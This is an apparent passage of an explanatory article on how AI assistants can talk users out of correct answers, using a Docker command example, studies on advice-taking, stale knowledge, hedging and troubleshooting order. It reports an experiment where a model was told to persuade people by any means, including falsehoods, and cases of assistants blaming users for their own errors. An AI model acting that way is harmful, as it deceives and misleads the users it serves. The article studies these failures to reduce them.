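| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | Right for about half | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | Right for about half | 90% | 88% | 89% |
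| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 95% | Always wrong | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 95% | Always wrong | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 US adults) | Yes | 90% | Right for about half | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment comes closest to misplaced self-doubt, because each participant had the right answer to the fifth question and was almost certain of it. Without feedback, 48 per cent of participants gave up that answer when the advisor had been wrong every time, and 38 per cent did when it had been right every time. The ten-point gap could easily be chance, so the advisor's record seems to have made no difference. The record mattered a great deal when participants saw the correct answers, as only 21 per cent gave up their answer when the advisor had always been wrong, compared with 67 per cent when it had always been right.

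The 67 per cent figure is the more worrying one for a company with a good assistant. After seeing the advisor be right four times, that share of participants dropped a correct answer because it told them to. Feedback protects people from an assistant that is usually wrong, but it also makes them more likely to accept a reliable assistant's occasional mistake. As assistants improve, more of their remaining errors will follow a run of correct answers, as the one on the fifth question did.

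Trust also seems to start high. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83 per cent of its first disagreements, before it had any record, while human advisors won half of theirs. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found little sign that good advice raised people's trust above its starting level. Mostly, people lost trust when they saw errors.

Arguing for an answer also persuaded more people than just stating it. In the third experiment, 17 per cent of participants changed their minds after seeing only a one-line message stating the supposed correct answer, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation. Conversations that opened with flattery succeeded more often, but the researchers did not vary flattery deliberately, so they can't say whether it made a difference.

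People can recognise that an advisor is unreliable and still follow it. Participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 per cent took its answer in the fifth discussion. Goddard saw something similar among just four doctors who called the prescribing software unreliable. Two of them still gave up at least one correct prescription because of its advice.

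Confidence in the particular answer did help. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI would change the minds of 82 per cent of people who were right and half sure, but 60 per cent of those who were right and 90 per cent sure. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no reliable difference. That fits poorly with the findings on radiologists, perhaps because students who rate their own physics as "advanced" differ less from one another than a trainee does from a specialist.

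These persuasion rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant would achieve. The researchers told the model to persuade people by any means, including false statements, and nobody was paid for being right. An ordinary assistant that gives an outdated command has no such instructions and may back down if the user objects, though it may sound just as confident.

### When a failed command counts as feedback

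In the experiments, feedback came immediately and showed exactly who had been right. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life is often late or missing, or reflects so many influences that a failure can't be attributed to the assistant.

Troubleshooting falls in between. The result usually appears within a second, but a message like "command not found" doesn't show whose error it was. A user who trusts the assistant will probably think the message points to a problem with their computer. They can then see four bad suggestions fail in a row and learn nothing about the assistant, much like the participants who never saw the correct answers.

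Users get much clearer feedback if they test their own answer separately. If a user types `docker compose` with a space and it runs, they know that their version works and that the installation is not broken. The test takes seconds, but someone who has already decided that they remembered wrongly has little reason to try it, so the assistant may have to suggest it.

Some mistakes cause no visible failure. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people repair faulty queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. With ChatGPT available, the participants finished 32 of the 43 tasks they attempted, but nine of the finished queries were wrong. A faulty query can run without an error and return a plausible list of the wrong customers. If the assistant talks a user out of a correct condition in such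 a query, the screen may look the same as if the advice had been good.

Users also learn from a model's successes. One experienced participant in that study reported using the model "without doubt" for syntax questions because it had so often done well on them. This is reasonable, but the stale Docker command was a matter of syntax too, and repeated success is how the advisor with the perfect record persuaded 67 per cent.

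### Surer of the answer, less sure of oneself

Two other studies found that AI advice makes people more confident, which seems to contradict the idea of misplaced self-doubt. The larger is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI almost always got wrong.

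In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, AI access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the AI a little less and answer somewhat more accurately, but they still rarely declined. Whether people requested the advice or it appeared unasked made little difference.

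The questions were hard, and most people didn't know the answers to begin with. The experiments therefore show people giving up "I don't know", which was often the right response. They don't test whether people give up a fact they know.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied how AI advice affects people's confidence in themselves. They had 300 people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and randomly gave about half of them an AI's suggestions for some of the events. The advice had no overall effect on how confident people felt in their own planning. But confidence before the task predicted confidence afterwards less closely among people who received advice than among those who didn't. Colombatto and colleagues interpret this as a boost to self-confidence. The evidence for the difference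 is weak (p = 0.042), and it could equally arise if unsure people gained confidence while sure people lost some.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues hint at that second pattern. On questions where people started out 21 per cent confident, their confidence rose to 76 per cent after they talked to the advisor, but their accuracy did not improve. On questions where they were right and 95 per cent confident, their confidence fell to 81 per cent. Part of that drop would probably have occurred without the advisor if people had simply answered twice, because the researchers had picked each person's most confident answer. Still, an advisor that always disagrees would probably make people who know little more confident and people who know the answer less confident.

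Confidence in an answer is also different from confidence in one's own knowledge. The Docker user can feel very sure of `docker-compose` because the assistant supplied it, while trusting their own memory less. A question about confidence in the final answer would record only the increase. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists, comes closer to separating the two kinds of confidence. When trainees kept their rating of a mammogram but changed how confident they were in it, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

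None of these studies followed users until the advice failed in practice. The mushroom experiments suggest that when it does fail, users whose confidence came from the assistant will put much of the blame on themselves.

### What an assistant could notice

Little research directly measures self-doubt in troubleshooting. Studies of debugging with language models tend to record prompts, edits and success rates, but not when someone stops believing something true. The SQL study comes closest to showing how such a moment might appear in a user's prompts, since Sullivan and colleagues classified 136 of them. Only about a quarter asked the model to find or fix the fault. The rest asked for an explanation or for help with a limited step, often to check the participant's own idea. One participant asked, "Is this close?" and another asked whether they could trust a query.

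The signs below are inferences from this behaviour and from the experiments on advice. Nobody has tested how well they identify misplaced self-doubt, and each also has a harmless explanation.

- **The user retracts a claim without new evidence.** They wrote earlier that the command has a space, and now they write that they must have misremembered. They may also have looked it up elsewhere without mentioning it.
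- **The user apologises for an error that nobody has established.** "Sorry, I've probably broken my setup" is a typical example, though many people apologise out of politeness.
- **The user redoes a step that had worked.** They reinstall Docker although it was starting containers that morning. Some people reinstall things as a matter of routine.
- **The user asks for approval of something they had stated as a fact.** This can be ordinary checking, as it mostly seems to have been in the SQL study.
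- **The user's commands change to match the assistant's.** They paste commands with a space until the assistant uses a hyphen, and then they use a hyphen too. They may have agreed for good reasons.

To judge whether a user had good reason to retract a claim or simply gave in, the assistant can check whether they saw new evidence first. This might be a page of documentation, the output of a version check or a trial of the user's own command. If the user saw only the assistant's contradiction and the failure of the command it recommended, they have learned nothing that counts against their original claim. In the Docker story, the failure is mild evidence that the user was right.

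However, most changes of mind after advice are improvements. The general practitioners changed 95 prescriptions from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 68 of those changes were for the better, even though the software was wrong 30 per cent of the time. With a more accurate assistant, the share should be higher. An assistant that met every retraction with "no, you were right the first time" would therefore mislead people more often than it helped them. When a user retracts a claim without evidence, the assistant has reason to check the claim before continuing.

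The assistant often lacks the information to judge who was right. Of the 60 prompts in the SQL study that contained or referred to a query, 33 gave no information about the task or the database, and only five gave all the information the participant had. Some participants left things out on purpose because they wanted a hint, not a solution. An assistant that sees three lines of someone's code should be slow to judge whether the person has made a mistake.

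Many users will show none of these signs. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the advisor opposed the participant's first answer in three of every five discussions, but participants openly disagreed in only 31 per cent of them. Users who don't voice disagreement also give the assistant one less reason to reconsider. When the advisor had to defend a false answer, it backed down in 11 per cent of conversations with people who initially disagreed with it and 3 per cent with people who initially agreed.

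In the experiment with general practitioners, the doctors wrote down a prescription before they saw the advice. Without that record, the experiment could not have counted the correct answers they gave up. An assistant can get a similar record if, before recommending a command, it asks what the user would normally type. If the recommended command fails, the user's own version is in the conversation and they can try it together.

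## Marking doubtful advice before the user acts on it

An assistant can prevent some misplaced self-doubt by marking the doubtful parts of its advice before the user acts on them. If the Docker user had read that the hyphen might be out of date, they would have had reason to suspect the assistant's command as well as the installation when they saw "command not found". Deciding what to mark is hard, because models tend to be as fluent and confident about outdated details as about current ones.

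### Details that go out of date

Some technical advice follows from how computers work. For example, two programs normally can't listen on the same network port at once, and an update is unlikely to change that. Other advice depends on details that somebody chose and can change, such as the hyphen in `docker-compose`, option names, menu paths, prices and part numbers. A model can't work these details out from general principles, and one wrong character can make them useless.

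Apple renamed System Preferences to System Settings in 2022, so years of instructions for Mac users start from a menu item that no longer exists. Prices can change within weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that in November OpenAI priced its GPT-6.2 Astra model 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only in September. Command spellings and part numbers can also differ between two machines on the same day.

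A wrong detail may be stale or invented. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by checking a model's answer against a timeline of correct answers. If asked for a football club's coach, a model that names a former coach is giving a stale answer, while one that names someone who never coached the club has probably made the answer up. A stale command is harder for a user to dismiss than an invented one, because a web search turns up old tutorials that agree with it.

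Advice can also fail when every tool it names exists. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote reference solutions. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but its weaker answers sometimes recommended a disk repair tool before telling the user to copy the failing drive. Running the tool too early can destroy the data, even if the command is right. GPT-5.4 also tended to give long, command-heavy checklists for computer repairs without identifying the most useful next step.

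Phone repair was the least safe area. Three of the six models scored below 0.25 on a 0-to-1 safety scale, often because they left out warnings about batteries. The ranking should be read with some caution because GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller relative of the winning model, assigned the scores. Rahman and colleagues also tested only first answers and scored each answer as a whole, so we can't tell from the scores how often a menu path or part number was wrong. The results still suggest that an assistant should mark risky steps as well as doubtful names.

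### Knowing about a change and giving the old answer

A model can contain information about a change and still answer as if the change had never happened. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied this using Vietnam's administrative reform of July 1, 2025, which reduced the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. They tested 67 models, partly by asking which province an old address was in.

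Twenty models gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform, so they evidently knew about it. But 14 of them gave only the new province in at most 11 per cent of their answers when the question didn't mention the reform. They usually named the old province, with no hint that it might be out of date.

The old addresses included the old province, so a model might have copied it. Phan and Nguyen therefore removed the province from the question, and 19 of the 20 models still gave the new province alone in at most 11 per cent of their answers. But the question still named an abolished district, which may have suggested that the user wanted the old boundaries. When the researchers used the new local names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly gave the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old one for 82 per cent of the names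 that had also existed before the reform. Some models apparently match their answers to the age of the question's wording. A user who pastes in a line from an old Docker tutorial may therefore be more likely to get an old command back.

Adding a date to the question ("as of" a month and year after the reform) helped most models, and six then gave only the new province every time. The date helped less in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), where developers often put today's date. With step-by-step reasoning off and the date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province at least 68 per cent of the time. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. A tool that looked up the date helped little, because five of six models without reasoning never used it.

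An assistant could therefore turn "How do I start my containers?" into "As of December 2026, how do I start my containers?" before answering. Adding a date can also introduce errors. With dated questions, two models began assigning places unaffected by the reform to neighbouring provinces. A date could likewise lead a model to replace a command that never changed.

Models were also more accurate about the main changes than about the details. When the question gave no date and didn't mention the reform, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 still named the correct successor for all 29 provinces that had been absorbed into others. But even when the question mentioned the reform, they gave the right new name for only 40 and 65 per cent of renamed local units, respectively. Similarly, a model may correctly report that there is a new version of Compose but be wrong about which of its options Docker renamed.

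### How often models guess

When a model lacks a detail, it can acknowledge the gap or guess. Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual recall in fields including law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

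Rates vary widely, from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at some settings to the 59 per cent that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55 per cent at the same effort. A model's rate does not show how much it knows. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra, and the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards.

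The rate doesn't show how often a model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 75 of 100 questions right and answers 59 per cent of the rest wrongly, which is about 15 questions. About 83 per cent of the answers it gives are right. Suppose another model gets only 50 right but answers just 4 per cent of the rest wrongly, which is 2 questions. About 96 per cent of its answers are right. The first model is more useful to someone who can check every answer, but the second is safer for someone who will paste the answer straight into a terminal.

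These rates also depend heavily on the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of its test. OpenAI's launch announcement for the same model gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company changed to 2 per cent within hours (Fortune, 2026). A product team can't take any of these figures as the chance that a Docker command is wrong.

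Artificial Analysis (2025) blames models' guessing partly on how the industry grades them. If a benchmark penalizes wrong answers no more than refusals, a model scores best by answering every question. The firm's own main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals.

### What a model can know about its own reliability

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. If a well-calibrated assistant marks a hundred commands as 80 per cent certain, about eighty of them should work. Calibration alone doesn't help a user decide which commands to check, because an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated even if it attaches "80 per cent" to every command.

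Stale knowledge makes the problem worse, because a model can confidently give an answer that used to be true. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company. For each of six models, they recorded whether the true answer had changed since the end of its training data. They tried to predict those changes from the model's behaviour, using methods such as measuring how certain its word choices were and checking whether repeated answers agreed in meaning.

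They scored each method by how often it ranked a changed fact as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The methods based on confidence, consistency and correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.56. This makes sense for the Docker command, because a model that learned the hyphen from thousands of tutorials can give the same answer ten times, and that consistency reflects only agreement among the tutorials.

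Elbadry and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93. A model can't have read about a change that happened after its training, so the probe probably detects how likely that kind of fact is to have changed. This signal was almost unrelated to the signals for uncertainty and correctness, so asking a model "are you sure?" may not reveal it.

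A developer with access to a model's internals could use such a probe to decide when to look something up. In a simulation that allowed checks on 20 per cent of facts, the probe found 63 per cent of the stale ones, compared with 49 per cent for a rule based on how quickly such facts tend to change and 45 per cent for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. Random checks would find only 20 per cent, so the uncertainty measure may be more useful in practice than its near-chance scores suggest.

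The models in this study were older and mostly small, with training data ending between September 2022 and June 2024, and none of the questions concerned software. The probe did reasonably well on types of fact it had not seen in training, scoring 0.82 on average, but nobody has shown that it works for commands. For an assistant without a probe, the rule about quickly changing facts is the most useful result. The assistant can mark command spellings and prices because these change quickly, even when it doesn't doubt a particular one.

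### Documentation goes stale too

Looking up a command should be safer than recalling it, but only if the page is current and applies to the user's machine. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed. They asked models questions first without a document and then with one that was genuine but outdated. The document overturned 30 per cent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 per cent of a Qwen model's. When the models were instructed to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent.

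Models were most resistant in software, where they abandoned between 17 and 35 per cent of their correct answers even when told to follow the document, compared with up to 91 per cent in medicine. Newer and more accurate models can still be misled. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

Putting dates on the documents did little to solve the problem. The researchers showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the advice stopped applying and one after, and the models barely changed their answers. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47.

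The label "I read this in the documentation" is incomplete. An assistant could find the hyphen in `docker-compose` on a genuine Docker page, because Docker still offers the legacy standalone version that needs it. A useful label gives the version the page covers and, if the page mentions it, the date the advice stopped applying.

### Which signals change what users do

Users still need good signals when models become more accurate. In one experiment by Bean and colleagues, language models working alone identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites this result in a review of how people respond to false AI answers. The review focuses mainly on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such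 as an airline, but most of the 18 studies it lists used other settings.

The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning may make people more sceptical without getting them to check anything, and people who check may still miss the error. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so they can't show at which step a warning failed.

General warnings had the weakest effects. Kıyak and colleagues found that the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

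Expressing doubt about a particular answer can be more effective. Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with an AI search engine that sometimes expressed uncertainty. First-person wording ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less likely to agree with the system and improved their accuracy. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The wording may also affect where users look for a fault. "I'm not sure" points to a gap in the assistant's knowledge, whereas a user who reads "it's not clear which command works" may suspect a problem with their computer.

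Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. By default, readers overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but the study by Elbadry and colleagues suggests that it often isn't when the error is a stale fact.

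In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on an AI's right and wrong answers alike, while citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations can make an answer feel complete and that sources make it easier to check.

Telling people where an AI tends to fail also looks promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of a system's typical errors, which improved error detection in three kinds of task. An assistant could say, for example, "Command names change between versions, and I often have old ones." Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject matter to test whether people check error-prone kinds of content more carefully, so marking commands and prices as error-prone categories is reasonable but untested.

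The position of a warning probably matters as well. Liu and colleagues logged 77 people working with a language model that sometimes gave plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading. Someone who pastes the first command before reading further will miss a hedge at the end of a long answer. In the Vietnamese study, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then added the change in 70 per cent of its answers, which helps a careful reader but not someone who takes the first name they see. When an assistant gives both the old and current spellings of a command, it should put the current one first.

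### The Docker message in seven forms

The table rewrites the assistant's first message in the Docker story. The word `up` tells Compose to start the containers.

| Form | First message |
|---|---|
| No mark | Run `docker-compose up`. |
| General disclaimer | Run `docker-compose up`. AI can make mistakes, so check important information. |
| Number | Run `docker-compose up`. I'm 80% sure this is right. |
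| Hedge on one detail | Run `docker-compose up`. I'm confident about `up`, but I'm not sure about the hyphen. |
| Label: recalled | Run `docker-compose up`. I'm giving this spelling from memory and haven't checked it against your version. |
| Label: read in documentation | Run `docker compose up`, with a space. Docker's current documentation gives this spelling for version 2 and later. |
| Label: run and checked | Run `docker compose up`, with a space. I ran `docker compose version` on your machine and it worked, so the spelling is right. I haven't started your containers. |

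The disclaimer could accompany any message, so it gives the user no reason to suspect the hyphen. The number is more informative, but the user can't tell whether the 20 per cent doubt concerns the spelling, the installation or their project. The number also looks more precise than current models can justify for facts that may have changed.

The hedge on one detail is the best of the first four, because the user knows what to change if the command fails. But the assistant can write it only if it suspects the hyphen is wrong, and an assistant with outdated knowledge may not. The assistant can use the "recalled" label however confident it is, because it only needs to know that it hasn't looked the command up.

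The last two messages contain a different command. The assistant has to check before it can honestly use either label, and in this story it finds the error by checking, before the user types anything. This may be the best argument for labels, though the experiments on wording didn't test it. In the final message, the assistant also states what it did not check. A working version command shows that the machine recognises the spelling, but the containers may still fail to start for another reason.

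An assistant without web or terminal access can honestly label its advice only as "recalled". It can still ask the user to run `docker compose version`, which takes a second and changes nothing on the machine.

### When every step carries a hedge

If an assistant marks every step as doubtful, the marks don't help the user decide which steps to check. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. If the assistant marks all 20, the user can only assume that each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that it marks three, and that in answers like this the marked steps include the wrong one 80 per cent of the time. Each marked step then has about a 27 per cent chance of being wrong, and each unmarked step about 1 per cent, so the user can check the three marked steps and carry on with the rest.

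Too many hedges can also make people reject good advice. Bo and colleagues tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Their 400 participants worked on logic problems and estimated quantities in images. Each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Some became more confident after choosing badly. Needless doubt about a correct command also harms novices, because they may have no better source.

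An assistant has to leave most steps unmarked. It makes sense to mark a step if a mistake would be hard to undo, or if the assistant hasn't checked a detail that changes often or varies between machines. In a typical answer about Docker, the assistant might mark the command's spelling and any step that deletes stored data, but not the advice to open a terminal in the project folder.

### Saying in advance what a failure would mean

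A mark alone may not be enough. The user might read "from memory", try the command and still conclude from "command not found" that the installation is broken. The assistant can prevent this by explaining beforehand how to interpret a failure:

> From memory, the command is `docker-compose up`, but command names change between versions. If the terminal prints "command not found", I'd suspect my command before your installation. If you normally type it differently, I'd try your version first.

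The assistant can write this knowing only that it didn't check and that commands change. It doesn't need to know that Docker changed the spelling. After reading the last sentence, the user in the story can also feel free to type the command they already knew, which would prevent the failure.

No experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested such a statement. The argument for it is that a bare error message lacks the clear feedback that protected people from a bad advisor in Jones and colleagues' experiments, so the user needs another reason to suspect the advice. Making the statement before the user acts should also help, because an assistant that first mentions its doubts after a failure may seem to be making excuses, and the user may already have started the reinstallation.

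The statement should quote the exact error, because Compose prints a different message that also ends in "not found" when it can't find a project's configuration file, and in that case the spelling was correct. "Suspect my command first" is better than "it will be my fault", because a missing folder in the path can produce the same error. [Working out which of them is to blame](#) comes after the failure, but the advance statement can start with the explanation that is quickest to test. Trying another spelling takes seconds, while reinstalling Docker can take an afternoon and wipe out settings.

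Advance statements don't help with steps that can't be undone. If an assistant recommends running a disk repair tool on a failing drive, the user may not discover the mistake until the files are gone. In that case, the assistant has to give the warning before the command and tell the user to copy the drive first.

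## Working out who caused a failure

In the Docker story, the assistant blamed a broken installation as soon as it saw the error. It could have found its own mistake within a minute by listing the other explanations and starting with the quickest to check.

### From failure to cause in six steps

1. Restate what should have happened and what happened instead. "You ran `docker-compose up`, the containers should have started, and the terminal printed 'command not found'." If the message came from a different machine, the user can say so now.
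2. List the candidate faults. The assistant's own instruction is always on the list, along with the user's typing, the environment and a misunderstanding between the two. "Something else" belongs there too, because the list may be missing the real cause.
3. Weigh the candidates. A rough order is enough if numbers would be guesswork.
4. Run the discriminating test that is cheapest for what it can settle. A discriminating test is a check whose result is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.
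5. Update the weights, and test again if two explanations are still close.
6. Only then name a cause.

Coding agents often settle on a cause too early. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 12 per cent of these, the agent had misdiagnosed the project, most commonly (41 per cent of misdiagnoses) because it had acted before gathering enough information. Some agents, for example, blamed cached data when the problem was in a single file.

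Gathering evidence seems to help more than thinking for longer. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a troubleshooting system that follows much the same steps. Its main example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start but works normally once it is running. The cause is a worn starting capacitor, though the pressure switch is an obvious suspect. The system can ask whether the motor hums during a failed start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which makes the switch a less likely cause, though a jammed motor might hum too.

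Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 solved cases from mechanical, electrical and hydraulic forums, with a language model playing the user. They scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the reported cause. A model that answered immediately scored 67.3, and comparing explanations first added only 0.2 points. A model that could also ask questions scored 72.8, and the full system scored 79.2. Without the part that looks for evidence against the leading explanation, the system's score fell to 74.0. Removing the numerical updating lowered the score by less than a point, so rough weights are probably good enough if the assistant lists the alternatives and tests them.

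The extra questions take time. Ten technically trained people who tried the system preferred it to immediate answers (4.5 against 3.0 out of 5) but rated it much lower for speed (3.0 against 4.8). The forum cases all began with a machine that was already broken, so the assistant's own advice was never a possible cause, and the experiment can't show whether such a system would include its own advice among the possible causes.

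### The Docker failure in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability that each explanation should have after a new piece of evidence:

> P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(result)

P(cause) is the probability of the cause before the evidence arrives. P(result | cause), the likelihood, is the probability of the result if that cause were the real one. To get P(result), the assistant multiplies these two numbers for each cause and adds up the products. Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

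The probabilities in this example are invented. The assistant initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to its own command being outdated, 0.20 to a typing error and 0.50 to a broken installation. The user then pastes the terminal text, which shows the command exactly as the assistant gave it. Next, the user runs `docker compose version`, with a space, which prints a version number.

| Explanation | At the start | Likelihood of the pasted text | After the pasted text | Likelihood of a version number | After the version check |
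|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's command is outdated | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| The user made a typing error | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The installation is broken | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

For the pasted text, the three products are 0.297, 0.010 and 0.495, which add up to 0.802. The new probability of an outdated command is 0.297 ÷ 0.802, or 0.37. The likelihood for a typing error is 0.05 rather than zero because the user might have mistyped the command once and then pasted a later attempt.

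The pasted text nearly rules out a typing error, but it is equally likely whether the assistant's own command or the installation was at fault. The installation therefore remains the more likely cause, by five to three. An assistant that stopped here would tell the user to reinstall Docker.

The version check can distinguish an outdated command from a broken installation, because it is 19 times as likely to print a version number if the command is outdated. An error would have been 19 times as likely if the installation were broken, and would have raised the probability of a broken installation to 0.97. The assistant should choose a test that could count against either side.

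The starting probabilities matter less after a good test. Suppose the assistant had been surer of itself, and had put the chance of an outdated command at only 0.10 and the chance of an installation problem at 0.70. After the same two pieces of evidence, the outdated command would still be the more likely cause, at 0.68 to 0.25. Running the version check a second time would add almost nothing, and an assistant that multiplied by the same likelihoods again would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

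### Why the assistant checks its own command first

After reading the pasted text, the assistant still thinks a broken installation is more likely than an outdated command, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.37. But it should check its own command first, because that takes half a minute and a reinstall takes twenty minutes.

Suppose there is exactly one fault, and each check shows for certain whether the fault is the one it tests for. A user who checks the command first spends half a minute on that and goes on to the reinstall about 63 per cent of the time, for an average of about 13 minutes. A user who reinstalls first spends twenty minutes and sometimes another half minute checking the command, for an average of just over 20. With these times, checking the command first is quicker on average as long as the assistant puts the chance of its own error above about 2.4 per cent.

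The general rule is to divide each explanation's probability by the cost of checking it, and to start with the highest result. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a paper that dates from 1996, prove it by swapping neighbouring checks. With three checks, the expected cost is:

> c₁ + (1 − p₁) × c₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂) × c₃

c is the cost of each check and p is the probability that it finds the fault. Swapping two neighbouring checks changes only their terms in the total, which is lower when the check with the higher p ÷ c comes first. In the Docker example, the ratios are 0.37 ÷ 0.5 = 0.74 for the command and 0.62 ÷ 20 = 0.03 for the installation.

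If a part can be inspected before it is repaired, only the cost of the inspection goes into the ratio, because the user has to pay for the necessary repair whatever order the parts are checked in. If the only way to examine a part is to replace it, as with a suspected corrupt driver, the full cost of replacement counts.

A test can also take more effort than it saves. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, another paper by Lín (2013), gives an example with three possible faults whose probabilities are a half, a quarter and a quarter. Every repair or question takes one unit of effort. Trying the most likely repair and then asking a question to choose between the other two takes 2 units on average, while trying the repairs in order takes 1.75. A question is worth asking when it takes much less effort than the repair it might avoid, as when a version check might avoid a reinstall.

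The order of steps should depend on the damage each could do as well as the time it takes. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, some models recommended a disk repair too early. The repair might take only a minute, but it should come late because the user can't undo it.

### When faults combine or tests mislead

The rule is reliable only when there is a single fault. Suppose the command is outdated and Docker's background service has also stopped. The user corrects the spelling and gets another error. An assistant that expects a single fault may conclude that the original spelling was correct and go back to the hyphen. To avoid this, it can compare the two error messages. If the first was "command not found" and the second is about the service, the new spelling worked and revealed a second fault.

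According to Lín's review, an efficient method can still find the best order if several faults occur independently. The problem becomes much harder when one fault makes another more likely, or when one repair can fix several faults. Lín proves that no efficient method can then guarantee an average cost below four times the best possible, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). If there is only one fault but the repairs overlap, recalculating the ratios after each failed repair keeps the average cost within four times the best possible. An assistant with three or four explanations can simply compare every order.

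The rule also assumes that repairs never introduce new faults. If the containers fail after a reinstall because settings are missing, the original question becomes harder to answer.

Tests can mislead in either direction. In the invented example, the assistant is at fault in 89 of every 100 cases where a version number appears, so accepting fault every time would produce 11 false admissions. On a machine that has only Docker's legacy standalone version, the check prints an error although Docker works and the hyphen is correct. Using the likelihoods in the table, the assistant would then lean towards recommending an unnecessary reinstall. Before a major repair, it should run a second test that would fail for different reasons, such as looking for a file called `docker-compose` on the disk.

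### What the user pastes and what the user says

A chat assistant sees only what the user gives it. If the user pastes an error without the command above it, the assistant can't tell what they typed. It also can't confirm much of what users report. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) lists completed steps and claimed expertise among the information that assistants must often take on trust.

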